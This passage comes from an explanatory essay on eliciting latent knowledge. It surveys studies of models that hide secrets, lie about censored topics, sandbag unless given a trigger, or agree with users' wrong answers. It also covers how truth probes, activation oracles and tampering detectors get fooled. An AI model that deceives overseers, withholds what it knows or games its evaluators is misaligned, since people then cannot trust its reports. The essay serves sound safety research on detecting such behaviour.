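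But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach a loss of 0 by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana". A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for those questions, and the reverse for the others, has a loss of 0 whatever the right answers are.

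Like the breaker's argument in the baseline round, this proof shows only that a bad probe would fit. Farquhar and colleagues could also run the training to see which probe it found. When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word. When they instead inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion, which is a small version of the human simulator.

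Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a clearer gap between what models knew and what they answered. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In one set of addition problems, models were trained to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on "Alice" prompts and tested them on "Bob" prompts. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

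The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference in AUROC between Bob's mistakes and Alice's correct answers. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75 per cent, which is an AUROC of about 0.79. Following Bob would give 0.53 and following Alice 0.87. Results varied a lot between subjects, and the probe recovered only 40 per cent on a set of science questions. Mallen and colleagues also tried ARC's idea of anomaly detection. A detector fitted only to Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

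Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They wrote short programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In some programs the robber takes the diamond but all three measurements still look right, perhaps because someone has left an equally hard rock and rigged the other readings. The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to use it to determine whether the diamond was really there, with correct labels only for programs without tampering.

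Four methods beat simple baselines on the vault dataset, but none matched a detector trained on the ground truth. The other three datasets were harder. In one, the model had to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, and no method came close to matching such a detector.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Training a probe on easy questions and applying it to hard ones is a version of ARC's baseline strategy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that this method had looked good partly because the test questions were too convenient. They tested it, along with several methods that use no labels, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their easy questions only asked which of two numbers was larger. The hard tasks included checking solutions to maths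 problems, judging public statements and spotting malicious computer commands.

Features more noticeable than the truth interfered with every type of method. In the maths problems, adding a remark that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the researchers asked whether public statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

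For the malicious commands, 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, as they might be in real use. No method that relied on these examples had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, and measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. A method equally confident about both would get 50 per cent, and no elicitation method reached 60. Combining methods or letting many probes vote helped only in some cases.

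The mix of maths and politics is artificial, as the researchers admit, and their models weren't trying to hide anything. Even so, someone using these methods on questions nobody can check would have no labels for detecting such failures.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a simpler example of how a method can miss what its users care about. The researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun, without telling the model. Their method searches for labels that the model rates as fitting together well. It did no better than guessing, because the model's standard for a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

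### Secret-keeping models

In 2025, researchers began training model organisms to know one particular thing and deny knowing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made three kinds. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows a coded instruction that comes with each question, such as one to reply in Polish, without revealing it. The researchers checked that each model used its secret, for instance by asking the gender model questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender.

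A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it the suspect's replies, along with the results of one elicitation method at a time. The correct answers were easy to establish because the researchers had chosen the secrets.

The most successful methods supplied the first few words of the model's reply, or of the user's next message, and had the model continue from there. With these methods, the auditor found the user's gender and the coded instruction more than 90 per cent of the time. Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret often doesn't appear in the activations at that moment. ARC's predictor should be easier to read in this respect, because it has to take the tampering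 into account to forecast the video.

No method worked well for eliciting the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. The researchers thought this was because training had strongly suppressed the English word, and they had more success when they asked for it in another language.

The activation methods looked much better in an earlier draft of the study. There, two of the models had trained almost entirely on material related to their secrets, which left unusually clear traces in their activations. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, the methods' advantage shrank. They also warn that a patient questioner might have uncovered these secrets through ordinary conversation.

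### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles are closer to what ARC meant by a reporter. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built them for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. They ran each model on some text, recorded its activations, and inserted these into the oracle's computation next to a question such as "Is this statement true?"

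If v is a recorded activation and h is the oracle's own activation at the place where v goes in, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it, so activations from different sources have a similar effect.

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of the examples came from a secret-keeping model.

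Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on the models that Cywiński and colleagues made. The oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read activations. For the coded instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the earlier method 52 per cent. On one of the three kinds of secret, the best method that didn't use activations still outperformed the oracle.

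They also taught models the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for the details. The oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time with the open models and 35 per cent with Claude Haiku 3.5. It may not be the only cause of the low scores. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. They may therefore not have stored the information in a form that is easy to read.

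The oracles often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. It is also hard to tell where a correct answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. This resembles the human simulator, because someone who had only read the text could have given the same answer. The oracles did poorly on the test with fictional people, which avoids this problem because the details appear nowhere in the text.

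### Chinese models and censored facts

Secrets that researchers implant in models may differ from those that arise in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studies models that Chinese developers trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Qwen3 models often refuse questions on these topics or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know more than they usually say.

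To establish the ground truth, the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, 90 questions 20 times each. They broke its answers into separate facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had a different model check them, which left more than 1,500 facts. They chose questions that a Qwen3 model answered especially badly, so the results don't show how often these models lie in general.

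Researchers tried about ten ways of getting two Qwen3 models to answer honestly. The largest improvement came from fine-tuning the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Over ten attempts at each question, the original model gave 26 per cent of the facts and the fine-tuned model gave 73 per cent. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have known the extra facts. The missing 27 per cent may include both facts it never learned and facts it still withheld.

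Two simpler methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. One was to first show the model 16 truthful answers to other questions. The other was to have it continue a plain piece of text instead of replying in its usual chat format. These methods may make a model worse at hiding things rather than more honest, since filling the prompt with random chat also made answers more truthful.

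Writing the start of the user's next message had been one of the best ways to expose the models with implanted secrets, but it made Qwen3's answers less honest than using no technique at all.

The censored models were good at recognising their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, the model did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the model directly whether it had just said anything false was less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B reported a falsehood more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Anthropic found in 2026 that, in some tests, fine-tuned lie detectors barely outperformed models that had only been given a prompt, and that larger prompted models often outperformed the fine-tuned detectors.

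None of the methods removed all the falsehoods.

### Hiding an answer or not knowing it

A model that gives a wrong answer may be hiding the right one or may not know it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to tell these cases apart with a method from criminal investigation. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto did the same with multiple-choice questions, measuring the model's activations instead of a suspect's reactions.

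The method first uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, it subtracts the average activations for the wrong options from the activations for the right one. Averaging these differences gives a direction, w. Each option in a new question then gets the score

rⱼ = xⱼ · w

where xⱼ stands for the activations for option j. Suppose activations were pairs of numbers, with right options averaging (3, 1) and wrong ones (1, 1). Then w would be (2, 0). An option at (4, 0) would score 8 and one at (1, 5) would score 2, so the method would pick the first as the answer the model recognises.

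Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method still picked out the right answer 70 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 40 per cent on questions the models didn't know and 25 per cent for guessing. It scored 85 per cent on a Gemma model that had learned to fail unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, and 63 per cent on a version whose mistakes imitated a weaker model's.

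However, after unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, the score fell to about its level on questions the model had never been able to answer. Light retraining can bring some of that knowledge back, so a low score doesn't show that the knowledge is permanently gone.

Dingeto also tested whether the model uses this direction or merely contains it. Adding w to the activations for a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when random directions were added. This result is close to one of ARC's informal signs of knowledge.

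Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs no separate honest model or collection of labelled facts. The experimenter still has to know the right answers to the questions that define the direction w, though a version without labels found a similar direction. Dingeto also acknowledges that a model trained to disguise what it recognises could defeat the test.

### Training for a stricter evaluator

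Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to prevent the problem during training. They accept that a model will learn to please whoever judges its answers, so they add a description of the judge to every training example. People who later use the model describe a better judge than any in its training examples. In ARC's terms, a model that simulates an evaluator is prompted to simulate one who can't be fooled.

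In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model on political articles with four different slants, labelling each article with its slant, and then asked the model for unbiased writing on new topics. An automated grader judged 64.8 per cent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained on the same articles without labels and 82.0 per cent for the original model before this training. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted articles.

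In the other experiment, a Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s was between 0.5 and 1.5, so accepting a wrong answer scored higher only when s was above 1. A label indicated how easily the evaluator was swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed, and it wrongly agreed with users 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent without labels.

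In six of the nine training runs behind that average, the model learned to follow the label closely, but in the other three it remained about as prone to agree as before. The task was also easier than ARC's problem, because the model had already earned more for honest answers over part of the range of s. Harris and colleagues describe both experiments as small proofs of concept.

### Did the models know what they denied?

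An experiment with a model organism means little if the model doesn't know the truth it seems to hide. Cooney, Africa and Irving report in *Did you lie?* that existing model organisms often lack this knowledge. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue, as a post on the paper explains. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the words by reflex.

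The researchers surveyed seven families of model organisms, and for most of them found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They think the developers had usually checked only that the behaviour appeared. Such a model may not be lying at all, so a detector that flags nothing may be correct, and one that flags a lie may have picked up something else. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new organisms and verified their hidden beliefs using the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

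This criticism applies less to some of the experiments. Cywiński and colleagues showed that their models used the secrets, and the censored Qwen3 models sometimes stated the facts outright.

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that hidden knowledge is so easy to elicit from earlier model organisms that success with them shows little about a method. They also found that newer organisms can resist elicitation far better while retaining the knowledge.

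### The results side by side

Every score below is an average, which limits what it can say about ARC's worst case.

| Experiment | What the model hid | How the experimenter knew the truth | Best method | Score | Average over a test set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Nothing on purpose | Labelled question sets | Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% correct | Yes, over ten question sets and five models |
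| Mallen and colleagues | Correct answers, when the prompt named Bob | Labelled question sets | Probe trained on Alice's easy questions | 75% of the gap on Bob's hard questions | Yes, over question sets and models |
| Cywiński and colleagues | The user's gender or a coded instruction | They chose the secret | Starting a message for the model to continue | Over 90% | Yes, over at least 1,000 replies for each |
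| Karvonen and colleagues | A secret word | The word was already on record | Activation oracle | 21% | Yes, over 20 models |
| Canavan and colleagues | Nothing; the task was to spot malicious commands | Labelled commands | Probe trained on comparing numbers | AUROC of 0.87 on the larger model, 0.67 on the smaller | Yes |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Facts on censored topics | Answers from an uncensored model, checked by another | Fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects | 73% of the facts, up from 26% | Yes, over 90 questions |
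| Harris and colleagues | Nothing on purpose; it tended to agree with wrong sums | Arithmetic | Describing a stricter evaluator | Wrong agreement down from 47.9% to 21.6% | Yes, and over nine training runs |
| Dingeto | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Answer keys | Comparing activations for the options | 70–87% | Yes, one average for each of eight models |

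## Why do these experiments speak only to average cases, and have stronger models changed that?

The experiments on hidden knowledge all compare a method's answers with correct ones over a set of questions. A good score is a reason to trust a reporter in the SmartVault only if the method works as well on facts nobody can check, knowledge that researchers hid on purpose resembles knowledge a model acquires by itself, and the test situations resemble those in which people will rely on the reporter.

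### Someone has to know the answer

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they graded their methods with labels that wouldn't exist for tasks beyond human ability. A probe trained without labels may find a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, but this doesn't reveal which side is true. They also used the labels to decide this, picking whichever side scored better. Someone using such a probe on questions nobody can answer would have no labels to check against, and might get every answer backwards.

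Researchers don't have to get the truth from human labels, but they still need a source for it. In the vault programs that Roger and colleagues wrote, running the program shows whether the diamond is still in the list. For another dataset, they had GPT-4 write stories about an AI that must make a profit and sometimes deceives its auditor, then asked GPT-4 whether the money was really there, using it "instead of reality for cost reasons". Casademunt and colleagues took their facts about censored topics from an uncensored model.

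When people know a fact, a model can report it correctly by imitating someone who knows it. One method that worked on the larger Qwen3 model had it continue a document contrasting a censored Chinese AI's reply with an unbiased AI's reply. The model wrote the unbiased reply and often included correct facts. In ARC's terms, this is a human simulator that simulates a better-informed person. It works for Tiananmen Square because the training text includes plenty of writing by well-informed people, but it would not help with an attack that no human has thought of.

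### Secrets that researchers plant

A model organism may also store its secret in an unusual way. The 2025 study *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the models they came from, on text unrelated to the organisms' training. The differences were clear enough for an AI investigator to work out what an organism had been trained to do. Ordinary training has many aims at once and would probably leave much weaker traces.

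Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much this depends on the training method. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They trained each quirk in seven ways, adjusting the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Tools that read activations did far better on some models than on others. The most realistic method, which mixed altered examples into a late stage of the model's original training, often produced models that were harder to read. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's output were generally harder still.

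This suggests that many experiments make elicitation look too easy, but a badly made model organism can also make it look too hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models that other researchers had trained to answer only "yes" or "no" about whether to buy a car. One of these models gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. An auditor would learn little from questioning it, but only because training had damaged its ability to explain. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. The models that regained the most general ability also tended to become easier to read with one of the tools, which turns a model's intermediate activations into words.

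Some implanted knowledge does look like ordinary knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F. Standard truth probes classified most such claims as true. The researchers then implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained probes to find the false ones. These probes found most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

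Even where the probes succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the artificial documents than in ordinary web pages. Researchers therefore have to check each model to know whether an implanted secret resembles natural knowledge. The censored Chinese models avoid this problem, but only for facts that people outside China can look up.

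### What an average leaves out

Suppose a reporter passes 3,000 tests, each on a plan chosen at random, without giving a single false answer. If it failed on a share p of such plans, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

With p = 0.001, this is about 5 per cent. The researchers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The reporter would have about a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the vault's AI then searches through 100,000 plans of the same kind, about ten should fool the reporter. The chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000 (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰).

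The search picks one of those ten plans if it looks better than the best honest plan. A plan that protects the diamond may leave signs of a struggle on the video, while a false picture can show a perfect room. If people would give the best honest plan 98 points out of 100 and the false picture 100, the search chooses the plan that produces the false picture. The reporter is then wrong about the one plan that is carried out, even though it is right about 99.99 per cent of all plans.

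The risk is smaller if many honest plans look just as good. Suppose 1,000 of them also get 100 points and the search chooses at random among the top plans. The chance of picking a bad plan is then 10 in 1,010, or about 1 per cent, which is still a hundred times the reporter's average failure rate.

| Plans searched | Chance that at least one fools the reporter, if 1 in 10,000 does | Random tests without a failure needed for 95% confidence that this chance is below 5% |
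|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | About 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | About 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | About 600,000 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | About 6 million |

The last column assumes that the search draws its plans at random from the same source as the tests. A search that uses each plan's rating to improve the next could reach plans that random sampling would almost never produce, so even 6 million tests might not be enough.

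For the measurement-tampering benchmark, Roger and colleagues wrote 76 templates by hand for actions that could lead to tampering, because this was simpler than training an AI to tamper. The benchmark therefore involves no search for other tricks and covers only those that people thought of. Having a human operator do the tampering in ARC's game had the same weakness.

### Forecasting rare failures

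Researchers can learn more from a test set if they measure near misses as well as failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a dangerous answer, even when that probability was tiny. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably as the set gets larger.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters. The forecast is then 10 to the power −2.25, or about 0.6 per cent, for 10,000 queries and about 2 per cent for 100,000.

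When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar success in using 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 queries to predict how risky the worst of the rest would be.

These methods could help with a search that picks the best of many random plans, since its choice is the kind of extreme case they forecast. But in both studies the later queries came from the same source as the test queries, and a search that improves its plans step by step would not meet that condition. The researchers also had to be able to recognise a bad answer. Jones and colleagues could look for a key word in instructions for making a dangerous chemical, but nobody can recognise a false "the diamond is safe" without knowing where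 the diamond is.

### What experiments can still settle

One clear failure is enough to refute a strategy, so researchers don't have to measure the worst case. They need to know the right answer only for the case that fails. Farquhar and colleagues found such a failure when their probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the truth. After that, a builder could no longer call this failure far-fetched and could argue only about how often it happens.

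Experiments can also measure how often training produces a human simulator, which neither ARC's game nor the theorem by Friedl and colleagues can do. Researchers could train the same reporter many times from different random starting points and count the human simulators. They would need many runs for a precise estimate. In the work by Harris and colleagues on describing a stricter evaluator, six of nine runs learned to follow the description closely. If the runs were independent, this is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent. With 67 successes in 100 runs, the range would be about 57 to 76 per cent. The result would still apply only to the kind of model and training data tested.

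Researchers could also search for failures by rewarding an AI for writing robber code that fools the reporter, in a vault program that still records whether the diamond is there. A reporter that the AI failed to fool would have passed a much harder test than 3,000 random plans, although a stronger search might still find code that fools it.

In many uses, nothing is searching for cases that fool the reporter. Suppose an engineer asks it 1,000 questions a year about code written by colleagues who have no reason to deceive anyone. A reporter that fails once in 10,000 questions will give about one false answer in ten years. If the engineer can accept that error rate, they don't need a guarantee about the worst case.

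Even then, the average has to come from the questions the engineer will ask, because the same model can look honest or dishonest depending on which questions are chosen. Casademunt and colleagues picked questions that a Qwen3 model answered badly, and they point out that they could easily have picked ones it always refuses, which would have made its scores much worse.

People could also limit the search. In the example above, searching 100 plans instead of 100,000 cuts the chance of including a failing plan to 1 per cent. Christiano and colleagues considered avoiding AI systems that pick plans people can't understand, but worried that such systems might work so well that someone would use one despite the risk.

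### What a computer can check

No model in 2021 clearly knew more than its makers could check. As of 2026, models regularly work out answers that the people questioning them don't know, and in mathematics a computer can often confirm those answers.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, note that AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise. OpenAI published a formal proof of its Navier–Stokes result, so a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does, but they don't have to trust the model that the proof is correct.

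This lets researchers come close to the experiment that was missing in 2021. They could train a reporter on mathematical statements that its labellers can judge, then ask it about statements that only an AI has proved or disproved. The labellers wouldn't know the answers, but a proof checker would supply the ground truth.

The best test questions would be those on which mathematicians were wrong. One of the open problems that AI agents settled was the unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It turned out to be false. A reporter that predicted what mathematicians believed before the disproof would probably have called it true, but a direct translator would have called it false if the model had already worked that out.

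The last condition matters because a model that hasn't yet found the disproof may not know the answer. Mathematics also differs from the vault in ways that could make honesty easier. A theorem has no camera to tamper with, and developers can use proof checkers to reward correct proofs during training, so a model could learn to be honest about theorems and still tell people what they want to hear about everything else.

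### Answers that take experts to check

In physics, people usually have to check the answers. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all the disputed answers proved right.

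Training a model on the uncorrected solutions would have penalised it for being right, just as a fooled labeller penalises the direct translator in the vault example. The physicists could correct the errors because they could redo the calculations.

The disputed answers are also some evidence against human simulation, since Astra answered correctly where the experts were mistaken. This evidence is weak because the solutions were unpublished, so Astra had little chance of predicting the experts' mistakes even if its training had taught it to copy them. A better test would use common expert mistakes, which a model could have learned from experts' writing.

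Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. Whoever wrote the problem could start with the equation and calculate the curve, which is much easier than working backwards. The operator who tampers with the vault and then labels the footage has the same kind of advantage. People can therefore still write some questions whose answers are easier for them to check than for a strong model to find.

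In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found many more faults in existing answer keys. They had physicists examine answers marked wrong on six benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the fault lay with the question, the reference answer or the grading in 148 of 152 cases. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal. On physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after the physicists corrected the grading and removed faulty questions.

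This took dozens of physicists, each working on problems in their own field. They audited only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark because they lacked the people and expertise for the rest.

To save work on four of the six benchmarks, the auditors checked only questions where all of a model's attempts had been marked wrong. This is a sensible way to find good answers that lost marks unfairly, but it can't find answers that agree with a mistaken reference. A human simulator that could predict the experts' mistakes would give exactly those answers and get full marks. To catch it, the auditors would also have to recheck some answers that had been marked right.

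### Waiting for the truth

With questions about the future, researchers can withhold the truth from everyone, including themselves, and score the answers later. *ForecastGym* (2026) does this by comparing models' forecasts with those of a market in which people bet on events. It uses the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Among the models released before the events were settled, the best scored 0.217. The market scored 0.176, so on these questions people as a group still knew more than the models.

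Such a test is hard to repeat once the answers are known. When the researchers searched the web again for 60 settled questions, the results from one search tool revealed the answer 87 per cent of the time. Filtering the results by date reduced this only to 60 per cent. The Brier score improved from 0.224 with search results saved before the events to 0.137 with the filtered results, which could be mistaken for better forecasting.

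Researchers also need many events. *Foresight Arena* (2026) calculates that about 350 predictions are enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 on its scoring scale, but the leading models differ by only 0.005 to 0.01. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of predictions, so detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 16 times as many predictions, or about 5,600.

These tests measure accuracy, but researchers could adapt them to study elicitation. They could record a model's ordinary forecast, a reporter's answer based on the model's activations, and the market price on the same day, then score all three once the outcome is known. The market price would stand for what people believe, so a human simulator would stay close to it. A reporter that consistently beat both the price and the ordinary forecast would probably be drawing on latent knowledge.

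The market is still more accurate than the models, so a reporter trained on outcomes can do better by predicting the market price than by translating what the model has worked out. Training would then favour the human simulator even though every label was correct. The experiment would work better on subjects where a model already beats the market.

Waiting also helps only if the truth eventually comes out. Friedl and colleagues note that something latent can later become observable, as Neptune did, but they don't expect this to happen for every fact people care about. If a false picture of the diamond stayed in place and nobody discovered the theft, anyone scoring the forecasts would record that the diamond was safe and mark down a reporter that had correctly predicted the theft.

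### Answers nobody can check

If nobody could ever check a fact, researchers would need indirect evidence that a model knew it, such as a part of the model's computation that seemed to track the fact and helped the model make predictions people could check. The results from mathematics and physics show that models can work out answers before people do, in fields where people or computers can then confirm them. They don't show that the models of 2026 know facts that nobody could ever check.

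The clearest candidates are models whose predictions people can test but whose reasons they can't follow. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues imagined a future in which the best way to understand biology was to train large networks to predict how living things behave. People might then know only that these networks predicted well. An experiment could confirm that a drug worked as predicted without revealing whether the network also contained information about a harmful effect that nobody had thought to measure.

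Developers could train a reporter on every question they can settle with computers, experts and time, then rely on it for the rest. This would cover far more than the labellers of 2021 could have judged, but it is ARC's baseline strategy with a larger set of easy questions. Training could still produce a reporter that predicts the result of the best available check, even where the model knows that the check would be wrong.
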